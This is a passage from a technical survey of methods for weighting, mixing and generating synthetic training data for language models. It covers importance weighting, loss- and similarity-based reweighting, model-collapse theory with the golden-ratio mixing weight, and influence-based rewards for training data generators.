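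The numerator still requires a model that has trained on the real data from its current state. Kuo and colleagues replace it with the quality checker, which gives

$$w_i = \frac{\hat P'(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat P(y_i\mid x_i;\theta_t)}.$$

Computing this weight takes only two forward passes. The quality checker processes each example once before training, and the current model's probability comes from the forward pass that training already includes.

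The logarithm of the weight is the current model's loss on the example minus the quality checker's loss. RHO-1 uses the same comparison to select tokens.

The derivation makes two large approximations. First, it treats a gradient step as an ideal Bayesian update. If the label's probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, Bayes' rule implies that training on this one example would make the full set of real labels four times as probable, which a single small step is unlikely to do. Second, the quality checker is a separate, fixed model, so the numerator leaves out everything the main model has learned from the generated data.

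The derivation assumes a fixed model when scoring examples, so the weight should be held constant when computing the gradient, even though its value changes from step to step. If the software also differentiated the weight, the gradient from an example whose label has a probability of 0.2 would be 2.6 times as large.

As the model learns an example, the denominator, its probability for the label, rises and the weight falls. A label with a quality score of 0.8 starts with a weight of 4 if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and ends with a weight near 1. With exact checkers and unlimited data, a model trained with IMP-Loss would learn the quality checker's probabilities, while one trained with DIMP-Loss would learn probabilities between the quality checker's and the generator's. If the quality checker gives one of two labels a probability of 0.9 and the generator uses it half the time,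 setting the gradient to zero shows that the DIMP-Loss model gives it a probability of 0.75.

### Results with small classifiers

Kuo and colleagues tested both methods on classifying the sentiment of financial news (Financial Phrasebank), detecting irony in tweets, and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). GPT-3.5 wrote about 10,000 examples for the first task and 3,000 for each of the others. The classifiers were versions of BERT-base, a text-understanding model with about 110 million parameters.

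One of the baselines was focal loss, which weights each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example whose label has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one whose label has a probability of 0.1 gets 0.81. Focal loss therefore emphasizes difficult examples, whether or not their labels are right. The table shows accuracy on real test data.

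| Training data and weights | Financial sentiment | Irony | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set (the quality checker) | 78.1% | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| Generated, no weights | 77.4% | 76.9% | 72.0% |
| Generated, focal loss | 79.3% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Generated, SunGen | 80.5% | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| Generated, quality checker's probability only | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Generated, IMP-Loss | 82.1% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
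| Generated, DIMP-Loss | 82.7% | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| Full real training set, no weights | 84.7% | 68.8% | 80.9% |

Both methods beat unweighted training on every task. On financial sentiment and paraphrases, most of the gain came from the quality checker alone, and dividing by the second probability added about a point. On irony, the division mattered more.

DIMP-Loss also took little extra time. On the financial data, ordinary training took 333 seconds, DIMP-Loss 372, IMP-Loss 733 and SunGen, which learns its weights by bilevel optimization, 2,680. DIMP-Loss also worked with a quality checker smaller than the final classifier. With BERT-base as the checker and BERT-large as the classifier, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8 points on the three tasks. IMP-Loss was more sensitive to the choice of checker. With a BERT-base diversity checker, it lowered BERT-large's accuracy on the irony task from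 78.8% to 74.2%.

The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Kuo and colleagues report the best of four random seeds, and they used the same small real dataset to write the prompts, train the quality checker and choose the final version of each classifier. The difference in accuracy between IMP-Loss and DIMP-Loss on financial sentiment is only seven of 1,212 test sentences.

The derivation doesn't fully explain the gains either. In theory, IMP-Loss should make the final classifier agree with the quality checker, but the quality checker was right on only 62.5% of the irony test, while the final classifier reached 81.9%. A likely reason is that each generated tweet appears with only one label. A low weight reduces the effect of that label but doesn't replace it, so the classifier still learns mainly from the generator's labels. The method may work more like a soft filter than a correction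 of one distribution to match another.

In a further test, Kuo and colleagues deliberately damaged real training data by swapping some labels, duplicating some examples and, for the financial task, adding 452 unrelated tweets. The damaged examples got lower weights on average than the untouched ones. Accuracy on financial sentiment was 82.6% with DIMP-Loss and 78.4% without weights.

The lower weights for duplicates suggest that the method can detect redundancy, but only indirectly. The denominator is the probability of the label given the text, which does not measure how common the text is. Training on an example twice makes the model more confident in its label, so the weight falls. The model is just as confident about a rare text with an obvious label, so that text would also get a low weight.

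### When the generated text itself is unrealistic

IMP-Loss drops the factor $P(x)/Q(x)$, so it has no principled way to correct for text that differs from what people write. For example, even if every label on the messages from the simulated customers described earlier were right, the weights would not correct for how those messages differ from real ones.

In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) separate the same two kinds of error in surveys that language models answer in place of consumers. A panel may contain too many young urban shoppers, or it may overstate how much they want to buy a product. Weights based on a shopper's profile can fix the first error if the panel includes enough shoppers of every kind, but they can't fix the second, because every simulated young urban shopper gives answers that are too positive.

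A weight that also depends on the answer, as in IMP-Loss, can favour more realistic answers if the generator sometimes gives them. Estimating such weights requires real answers from similar people. Corrections that match the overall average can make results worse for some groups. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which a correction for the whole population increased bias in the estimates for women by 58.5%.

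These limits matter more for language models than for classifiers, because a language model trains on the text of the response itself. *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* (Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier use of importance weighting with large models that filtered out a model's own correct answers when they had drifted too far from the real distribution. The paper's own method uses a much simpler signal, the loss on each sample.

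### Weights from the loss

Sow and colleagues set each example's weight from its current loss. They consider a small validation set unsuitable for pretraining a general-purpose model, so their method uses no trusted data. They reason that a model has little left to learn from an example with a low loss. Wu likewise lists insufficiently challenging data among the defects of training sets, arguing that too many simple examples make a model stop improving early and generalize poorly.

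A theorem supports the idea under strong assumptions. Suppose that there are $M$ examples with weights that add up to one, and that $\theta^*$ is the best possible model. The theorem's upper limit on the remaining training loss contains the term

$$\delta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{1}{M}-w_i\Big)\big(\ell_i(\theta_t)-\ell_i(\theta^*)\big).$$

With equal weights, this term is zero. If the losses on two examples are 3 and 1 above their lowest possible values, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make the term $-0.25\times 3 + 0.25\times 1 = -0.5$, which lowers the limit. The proof requires that no example has more than twice the equal weight, so that a few outliers can't dominate. It also assumes that the losses are convex and that a single model can reach the lowest possible loss on every example.

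The last assumption fails when a dataset contains errors. If the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is Paris in one example and Copenhagen in another, no model can predict both with certainty. The wrong answer keeps a high loss however long the model trains, so the rule keeps giving it a high weight.

Sow and colleagues compared three weighting rules. Each rescales the losses to values $h$ between −1 and 1, computes a score $s$, and sets the weights in proportion to $e^{s/r}$. The temperature $r$ starts high, which makes the weights nearly equal, and falls during training. LinUpper uses $s = \min(h+1,\,1)$, so the weight rises with the loss up to a limit. Quadratic uses $s = 1-h^2$ and favours medium losses, while Extremes uses $s = |h|$ and favours both ends. For losses of 1, 2, 3 and 5 and a temperature of 1, the weights are as follows, scaled to average 1:

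| Loss | LinUpper | Quadratic | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.59 | 1.34 |

Weighting examples by loss adds almost no computation because training already produces the losses. This also makes it easy to include in standard software. The DataFlex framework from Liang and colleagues has seven methods for selecting data and three for mixing sources, but only one for weighting examples, which uses the loss.

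LinUpper worked best. Sow and colleagues used it to pretrain a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of web text and a 7-billion-parameter model on about 175 billion. Average accuracy on 19 tasks rose from 46.6% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 51.1% for the larger one. The larger model improved on 14 of the tasks.

The table shows where such gains come from. It lists the loss of a GPT-2-type model with 300 million parameters on new text from each of seven sources.

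| Source | Equal weights | LinUpper |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| Common Crawl (web text) | 4.22 | 4.15 |
| Books | 4.02 | 3.96 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | 2.50 |
| Scientific papers | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | 1.72 |

LinUpper improved results on the sources with the highest loss and worsened them on code, which had the lowest. It seems to have shifted some of the model's training from code to web text. A developer who wanted a coding assistant would consider this a mistake, and weights based on loss alone can't account for that goal.

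*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) introduces an opposite rule, called LARE, which weights each domain of text by one over the square root of its average loss, so a domain with a quarter of the loss gets twice the weight. LARE then rescales the weights to average 1 over all tokens. In a test on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, it settled close to fixed weight ratios of 1:2 and 1:3. Its final result was competitive with that of the fixed 1:2 ratio, which normally takes several trial runs to find.

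The two rules are compatible in principle, since LARE compares whole domains and LinUpper compares single examples. Still, they show that a high loss alone is not a reason to raise or lower a weight. *ToReMi* (2025) therefore bases weights on an example's topic as well as on how the model learns it.

The loss is especially hard to interpret on generated data. Repetitive text has a low loss, so LinUpper would correctly reduce the weight of a metaphor repeated hundreds of times. If the generator repeats a wrong answer, the loss and weight of that answer also fall, but only after the model has learned the mistake. A rare wrong answer has a high loss and can gain weight. In a long response, an error may barely affect the weight. One wrong token with a loss of 4.6 adds only 0.046 to the average loss over 100 tokens, so the weight mostly reflects the style of the other 99.

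### Self-influence

An earlier method used the size of an example's gradient instead of its loss. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, measured self-influence, an example's effect on its own loss. With TracIn's formula, this is the gradient multiplied by itself,

$$\nabla\ell_i^\top\nabla\ell_i = \|\nabla\ell_i\|^2,$$

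which requires neither a validation set nor an inverse Hessian.

They first checked what the score detects. They used mT5-base, a multilingual language model, to score 10,000 texts in each of English, Hindi and Bengali, then shuffled the words within each text and scored the texts again. The shuffled texts scored much higher on average, as did English text from an unfamiliar domain. A high score can therefore indicate either nonsense or something new and useful.

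PRESENCE deals with this ambiguity by reversing its weighting during training. It rescales the scores $s_i$ in each batch to have a mean of zero and sets the weights in proportion to $e^{\tau s_i}$. At first $\tau$ is positive, so surprising text counts for more. Later it is negative, on the assumption that text still surprising to a well-trained model is probably noise. For scores of −1, 0 and 1, a $\tau$ of 1 gives weights of 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00, and a $\tau$ of −1 gives the same weights in reverse order.

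PRESENCE saves computation by scoring small groups of examples called microbatches, whose gradients large training runs often compute separately anyway. But a bad example then gets the same weight as the good examples in its group.

The best evidence that the scores measure quality comes from a simpler filtering experiment, in which Thakkar and colleagues pretrained mT5-base on different subsets of the text. On TyDi QA, which tests question answering in 11 languages, the model reached 51.6 when the highest-scoring examples were removed, 47.9 when the lowest-scoring ones were removed, and 49.1 when it was trained on a random sample. The order was the same on the four other tests.

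With PRESENCE itself, mT5-base improved from 49.2 to 53.2 on TyDi QA, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points on the other tests when fine-tuned on English data alone. mT5-large gained far more, rising from 64.2 to 77.8 on XQuAD, another question-answering test. That comparison is hard to trust, because the unweighted mT5-large did much worse than the unweighted mT5-base (72.9). Something probably went wrong in training the larger baseline, and PRESENCE may have helped mostly by avoiding that problem.

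PRESENCE and LinUpper also follow nearly opposite schedules. PRESENCE favours difficult text early and easy text late, while LinUpper starts with nearly equal weights and increasingly favours difficult text. Both papers report gains, but on different models and data, so it is unclear which schedule is better. The late stage of PRESENCE looks risky for generated data, because repetitive text and repeated mistakes produce small gradients once the model has learned them. That stage would therefore give them more weight and rarer text less.

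### Similarity to trusted text

Weighting by similarity uses the validation set again, giving more weight to examples whose embeddings lie close to those of the trusted examples in that set. One simple rule sets the weight proportional to $e^{c_i/\tau}$, where $c_i$ is the cosine between example $i$ and the average trusted example. With cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and a $\tau$ of 0.5, the weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.37, 1.12 and 0.50. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, they are 2.18, 0.80 and 0.01, and the effective sample size falls to about 1.7. The weights therefore depend strongly on the choice of $\tau$ as well as on the similarity measure.

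Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, introduced ADAPT, which keeps every example in the dataset and updates similarity-based weights while the model trains. The weights first emphasize broad patterns, then finer differences in meaning. With the same amount of computation, ADAPT consistently did better in instruction tuning and large-scale pretraining than both methods that select or mix the data in advance and earlier methods that adjust it during training.

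Similarity takes little computation because embedding a text requires a forward pass but no backward pass. It can also be a strong signal, as the earlier results for RepSim and RDS+ show.

The main weakness of weighting by similarity is that similar texts can have very different effects on training. The solutions "the median is 4.5" and "the median is 5" have almost the same embedding, although one is wrong. Near-copies of a trusted example also all get high weights, even when one copy would be enough. Similarity is better suited to correcting drift, because a long, formal message from a simulated customer should lie further from real messages than a short, vague one does. But the embedding has to capture style as well as topic, or every message about a return will look equally realistic.

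## One shared weight for all synthetic data

A developer can also weight generated data without scoring any example. The real data gets a total weight of $w$ and the synthetic data gets the rest:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{w}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{real}}\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{1-w}{m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{synthetic}}\ell_j(\theta),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of real and synthetic examples. With 1,000 real examples, 10,000 synthetic ones and $w = 0.5$, each real example counts ten times as much as each synthetic one.

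Since there is only one weight to choose, the developer can retrain the model with several values and keep the best. This requires no gradients for individual examples or curvature matrix, and tuning one number can't overfit a validation set by much.

### Model collapse

The choice of $w$ matters most when models train repeatedly on their own output, because quality can then decline from one generation to the next, which is called model collapse. A model that only estimates a mean shows how this happens. Let $s$ be the variance of the mean of one batch of samples. The first model fits a real batch, so its error has variance $s$. Each later model fits a batch drawn from the previous model, which adds another $s$. After ten rounds of training on generated batches, the variance is $11s$. If the model also estimates the spread of the data, that estimate eventually shrinks to zero, so rare values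 disappear.

Language models have declined less. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which is an increase in loss of 0.12 to 0.41.

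Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They also object that many of the alarming results come from experiments that delete all earlier data after each round, which developers don't do.

Keeping the old data helps a lot. In the example of the mean, suppose the developer keeps the original real batch and adds one synthetic batch per round. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance then levels off at $\pi^2 s/6$, or about $1.64s$. But the original batch alone gives a variance of $s$, so the synthetic data still makes the estimate worse.

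### The golden ratio

Synthetic data can improve the estimate if new real data arrives in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies a developer who collects a new real batch each round, generates a synthetic batch from the previous model, and discards everything older. Privacy rules that limit how long a company can keep user data could create this situation.

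Suppose that both batches have the same size. The mean of the real batch has variance $s$. The mean of the synthetic batch has variance $s + V_{t-1}$, because it combines new sampling noise with the error of the previous model. The errors are independent, so the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$V_t = w^2 s + (1-w)^2\,(s + V_{t-1}).$$

After many rounds the variance stops changing. Setting $V_t = V_{t-1} = V$ and solving gives

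$$V = s\,\frac{w^2 + (1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero leaves

$$w^2 + w - 1 = 0, \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

This is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the variance at this weight is also $0.618s$.

| Weight on real data | Long-run variance |
|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | $s$ |
| 0.618 | $0.618s$ |
| 0.5 (simple pooling) | $0.667s$ |
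| 0.333 | $s$ |
| 0.1 | $4.3s$ |
| 0 (synthetic data only) | no limit |

The best weight lowers the variance by 38% compared with using the latest real batch alone, but by only 7% compared with simple pooling. If the real data gets less than one third of the total weight, adding synthetic data makes the variance higher than using the real batch alone.

The synthetic batch helps because the previous model learned from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. If the developer had kept ten real batches, their average would have a variance of $0.1s$, far lower than any weight can achieve here. The golden ratio is therefore the best weight when earlier real batches have not been stored, and does not show that synthetic data adds new information.

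The weight becomes more important when synthetic examples outnumber real ones. With $k = n/m$, the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2},$$

and the long-run variance is $w^* s$. With ten synthetic examples for every real one, the real data should get 27% of the weight, so each real example counts 3.7 times as much as a synthetic one. The variance is then $0.27s$, compared with $0.52s$ for simple pooling.

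### Regression and interpolation

He et al. prove that, with large batches, the same formula holds for a family of models that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. In simulations with 100 real and 100 synthetic examples per round, the error was lowest at a weight of about 0.62. They also tested logistic regression on a dataset of 48,842 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The best weight was again close to 0.618. But they measured error against a logistic regression fitted to the whole dataset, so this test gives little evidence about what happens when the model describes the data poorly.

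Large neural networks can have more parameters than training examples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) studies this case in linear regression, where many sets of coefficients fit the training labels exactly. The paper's first estimator picks the set with the smallest norm. The mixing weight affects only the part of this estimator's error that comes from noise. That part depends on the weight through the same fraction as in the formula for $V$, so the best weight is again 0.618.

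They also let the weight change from round to round. The best sequence follows

$$w_t = \frac{1+w_{t-1}}{2+w_{t-1}}, \qquad w_0 = 1,$$

which gives 0.667, 0.625 and 0.619 in the first three rounds. A fixed weight therefore loses very little.

The golden ratio is not always the best weight. Ridge regression adds a penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero, and the best weight then lies between 0.5 and 1. It approaches 1 as the penalty grows, presumably because the synthetic labels come from a model whose coefficients are already too small, and training on them repeats the error. With very noisy data, it can be close to 0.5. If the developer reuses the original real labels instead of collecting new ones, the best weight is exactly 1, which means synthetic data doesn't help.

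### When the best synthetic share is zero

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that the best weight for synthetic data falls to zero as the dataset grows.

The difference comes from their assumptions about the generator's errors. In the golden-ratio setting, the previous model is wrong only because it saw a limited number of examples, so larger batches improve the real and synthetic data equally. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mismatch between the two, which more data doesn't reduce.

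The example of the mean shows the effect. Suppose that an outside generator produces samples whose mean is off by $b$. The expected squared error of the weighted estimate is $w^2s + (1-w)^2(s+b^2)$, and the best synthetic weight is

$$1-w = \frac{s}{2s+b^2}.$$

Let each sample have a variance of 1 and let $b = 0.1$. With batches of 100, $s$ is 0.01 and the synthetic data should get a third of the weight. With batches of 10,000, $s$ is 0.0001 and the synthetic data should get about 1%. The larger batch reduces the noise but not the generator's bias, so the bias matters more.

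The golden-ratio result also fails under a constant bias. If each round of generation shifted the mean by $b$, a developer using a weight of 0.618 would end up with an estimate off by $0.618b$, however large the batches were.

Dohmatob and colleagues work with linear regression, in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. Let $c^2$ measure the difference between the rules, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels, $d$ the number of input features, $N$ the total number of examples and $p$ the synthetic share. With much more data than features, the error of unweighted training is approximately

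$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p^2c^2.$$

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With 100 features, $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$ and 10% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01. The two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, and at a million the mismatch causes 99% of the error. According to the paper, even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In this example, using 1% lowers the second term to 0.0001, so that term would matter only at around a million examples.

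Experiments partly support the theory. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where another network supplied the synthetic labels, the error stopped falling as the dataset grew unless the synthetic share was close to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories generated by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement from additional data, and the researchers expect progress to eventually plateau or become very slow.

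The two theories agree more closely when the model generates new synthetic data after each round. Each round then multiplies the original squared mismatch by $p^2$, so with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, 0.1% of it is left after five rounds. The formula for the long-run error gives two thirds of the error from training on the real half alone, which matches the table above for a weight of 0.5. In the experiment, however, five rounds of mixing did worse than training on the real half alone, possibly because some of the mismatch remained.

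Changing the order of training is another way to avoid a permanent error. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, also assume a fixed mismatch, but analyze one pass of SGD. Shuffling the two kinds of data together leaves an error that more data can't remove. Training on the synthetic data first and then the real data avoids this, because the real examples gradually correct what the model learned from the synthetic ones. G-DAUG, described earlier, used the same order.

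### When the developer can't tell which data is synthetic

A shared weight requires the developer to know which examples are synthetic. That is easy for data the developer generated, but much harder for text from the web.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a model that pools all the data it has collected without distinguishing the sources. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimated mean and spread converge to the true values. The real share can even fall to zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of constant size, a share that falls like $1/\log t$ meets the paper's criterion, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ does not.

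Convergence can still be very slow. Amin and colleagues find that the variance of the mean after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/t$ when at most half of each batch is synthetic. For a larger synthetic share $\alpha$, it falls in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\alpha)}$. With 90% synthetic data, halving the variance takes about 32 times as many rounds, while with real data it takes twice as many.

Weights can help even here, because the developer knows when each batch arrived. Amin and colleagues show that giving extra weight to the first batch, which is entirely real, works better than weighting all batches equally when the later batches contain enough synthetic data. They also construct a simple classification problem in which models trained on the pooled data stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models.

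No one has established a minimum share of real data for language models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact minimum an open question and notes that an earlier bound can be meaningless for distributions over very many outcomes.

### Good and bad examples get the same weight

A shared weight, like each of ScaleBiO's source weights, applies equally to right and wrong answers. If 200 of 1,000 generated solutions are wrong, they keep 20% of the synthetic data's total weight, however low the developer sets the shared weight.

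He et al. prove that separate weights for synthetic samples would not improve their estimate of a mean. This result holds because all their synthetic samples come from the same distribution and none is recognizably worse than another. In a set of generated solutions, however, a developer can often find the wrong ones by running tests or checking the final answers.

A shared weight is more useful after filtering than as a replacement for it, because removing the wrong solutions reduces the mismatch, so the remaining data can safely have a higher weight. Driss and colleagues weighted each example separately when they combined human and Gemini labels, but one well-chosen weight for all the Gemini labels might have given part of the benefit.

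### Mixtures in language-model training

These theories assume conditions very different from those in which developers usually train language models. In them, synthetic data is either an unfiltered sample from the previous model or a set of labels with a fixed error, and every difference from the real data counts as harmful. But a developer may want the model's answers to be better than the average web page. Synthetic text from a stronger model can also contain knowledge and reasoning that the real training set lacks.

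Developers therefore usually find the proportions by experiment. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained models on mixtures of web text and three kinds of synthetic text. For web text rewritten by a model in a high-quality style, the best share was consistently about 30%. For text rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For generated textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. The first result puts 70% of the weight on real data, which is not far from the golden ratio, but the best share varies between types of text, which suggests this is a coincidence.

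*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of synthetic data rose with model size, from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. This is rather weak evidence of a trend, because the experiment compared only three shares and the larger model's best was the highest of them. Still, the result goes against Dohmatob and colleagues' prediction that larger models are usually harmed more by synthetic data.

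The source of the synthetic text also matters. According to *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), studies that use a stronger model as a teacher typically find that purely synthetic data trains a student much more efficiently, though the student's ability eventually converges to the teacher's. In the paper's own experiments, a mixture of real and synthetic text worked best, because repeating the real text helped less and less.

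Even the quality of the source text isn't a reliable guide to the right weight. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers replaced half of a set of high-quality web text with low-quality web text that a model had rephrased. The average score rose by 1.17 points, although a theory that treats all synthetic text as a noisier copy of real data would predict a loss.

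## Using influence to change the generator

Weights can only change the emphasis on text that already exists. If a generator never writes a vague customer request, no set of weights will add one, and a low weight on a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. In the experiments described earlier, rewriting answers had much larger effects than reweighting them. A developer can also train the generator to write differently, using the influence score as a reward. Text that would lower the target model's validation loss gets a high reward, so the generator learns to write more text like it. ProGen did a simple version of this by putting its best-scoring reviews in the generator's prompt.

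### From score to reward

A positive influence score marks a harmful example, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to adjust the generator. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the generator writes several texts for the same prompt. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the generator to make texts with positive results more probable and texts with negative results less probable.

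If the generator had written the earlier points 1, 2 and 6, their rewards would be 2, 1 and −3, which GRPO converts to 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. Doubling every score would leave the converted values unchanged, so scale errors from inaccurate curvature do little harm here.

Other errors become more dangerous, because a generator can write new points, while a weighting method can only choose among the existing ones, here 1, 2 and 6. The influence formula is linear, so in this example the reward for a new point $x$ is $3 - x$. A generator could write −100 and earn a reward of 103, but adding that point to the other three would raise the validation loss from 0.5 to 306.

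In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) measured the reward for each of about 10,000 generated examples by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it for one step and recording the change in the model's loss on a reference set. Kuo and colleagues had rejected this calculation as infeasible. Li, Yu and Xiong then paired helpful examples with harmful ones from the same prompt and trained the generator to prefer the helpful ones.

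Li and colleagues judged the result by comparing answers from two Llama models, one trained on the tuned generator's data and one on the untuned generator's. After a correction for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the first model's answers 54.9% of the time. Data from GPT-4o, a much stronger generator, gave 55.0%. When they left the generator unchanged and prompted it with the most helpful half of its examples, much as ProGen did, the figure was only 50.6%.

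### Training a model to write instructions

Developers can't always train the generator, which may be very large or run only on another company's servers. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OptimSyn*, a paper at the ICLR conference, leave the generator unchanged and train a smaller model that writes its instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads a source document and writes five rubrics. Each describes what a good question and answer about the document should be like.
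2. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes one question and answer for each rubric.
3. The target model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model after brief training on an initial batch, provides the gradients for the reward. As in LESS, the score is based on the cosine between the validation gradient and the update that Adam would make for the example. Pairs that are trivial, unsafe or wrongly formatted get a penalty instead.
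4. GRPO updates the model that writes the rubrics.

The cosine can't exceed 1, so extreme text like the point −100 can't get an enormous reward. Training also made the rubrics more specific, replacing words like "focus" and "short" with terms like "completeness" and "information density".

Fan and colleagues applied the method to excerpts from 223 books on the humanities and social sciences, and to medical documents. They fine-tuned the base model on the resulting questions and answers, then compared it with models fine-tuned on existing datasets and with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The table shows average scores on six tests per domain.

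| Domain | Base model | Best existing dataset | Qwen's tuned version | OptimSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 27.7 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| Medicine | 45.3 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.4 |

OptimSyn had a higher average than any existing dataset, but it scored highest on only four of the twelve tests and tied for highest on a fifth. Fan and colleagues call the gains consistent across domains, which is true relative to the base model but overstates the advantage over other datasets. The datasets also differ in their sources and generators, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the influence reward.

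A better test changed only the reward. On the medical tests, the influence reward averaged 53.4, compared with 50.1 for the best of three rewards based on text quality. In another comparison, where both methods used a smaller, 30-billion-parameter generator, OptimSyn averaged 50.2 and Montessori-Instruct 48.3 after two rounds.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict accuracy after training. They drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 generated examples and fine-tuned a separate model on each. A curve fitted to the subsets' influence scores explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. These results are more encouraging than most of the retraining results described earlier, perhaps because each subset was the entire training set rather than a small change to a large one.

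Synthetic and real texts could be close together in embedding space and still have very different influence on the target model. For instance, a synthetic question can match the subject and style of real ones but teach the model only what it already knows. Datasets whose gradients resembled those of the validation set produced better models, while closeness in embedding space often failed to predict improvement. However, the evidence for this contrast comes mainly from plots of a few datasets, and similarity did well in the earlier tests of RepSim.

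In the medical experiments, the validation set was the test split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that was also one of the six final tests. The target model never trained on these questions, but they determined the rewards, so the MedQA score can't show how well the method works on new questions. The other five tests are better evidence of this.

The method also needed a fairly large validation set. With 100 random MedQA questions, the average score was 46.7, barely above the base model. With 800 it was 53.3, about the same as with all 1,273. A set of 100 questions chosen to cover different skills gave 50.5, so variety partly made up for having fewer questions.

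### New text for pretraining

The clearest comparison between selecting text and generating it comes from pretraining. Yu and Xiong (2026) studied what to do when real text runs out in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Their method, SynPro, trains a 1-billion-parameter generator to rephrase web pages or turn them into formats such as questions and answers. Whenever the language model being pretrained stops improving, SynPro updates the generator, which then writes new versions of the same pages.

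Its reward combines text quality, faithfulness to the source page and influence. To measure influence, Yu and Xiong compare the current model's loss on the new text with the loss of a copy trained on a reference set. This is similar to how ScaleBiO compares its plain and guided copies. The measurement takes two forward passes per text and no backward pass.

The table shows results for a 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion tokens of real text. The last column shows what share each method closed of the gap between repeating the real text and training on unlimited fresh text.

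| Method | Average accuracy on nine tests | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the real text | 46.8% | 0% |
| Select real text by influence | 47.1% | 9% |
| SynPro without the influence reward | 49.1% | 52% |
| SynPro | 50.3% | 79% |
| Unlimited fresh text | 51.2% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from new versions of the text, and a substantial part came from the influence reward. Selection could add little, since the model had already trained on every page several times.

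The generator had learned from far more text than the 0.8 billion tokens, so it could have passed on outside knowledge. To test this, Yu and Xiong built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model, and the method still closed 68% of the gap.

The faithfulness reward was essential because the other rewards did not encourage the generator to keep to the facts in the source text. Without it, SynPro closed only 39% of the gap, and only 55% of the question-and-answer texts were faithful to their source, compared with 96% for the full method.

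### A reward for every text in a dataset

OptimSyn and SynPro estimate the effect of a small training step. The Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), from *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, uses the exact metagradient instead. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the generator, $D$ a dataset it writes, $\mathcal{A}(D)$ the target model after training on $D$, and $\Phi$ the quantity to increase, such as minus the validation loss. The goal is to maximize

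$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big].$$

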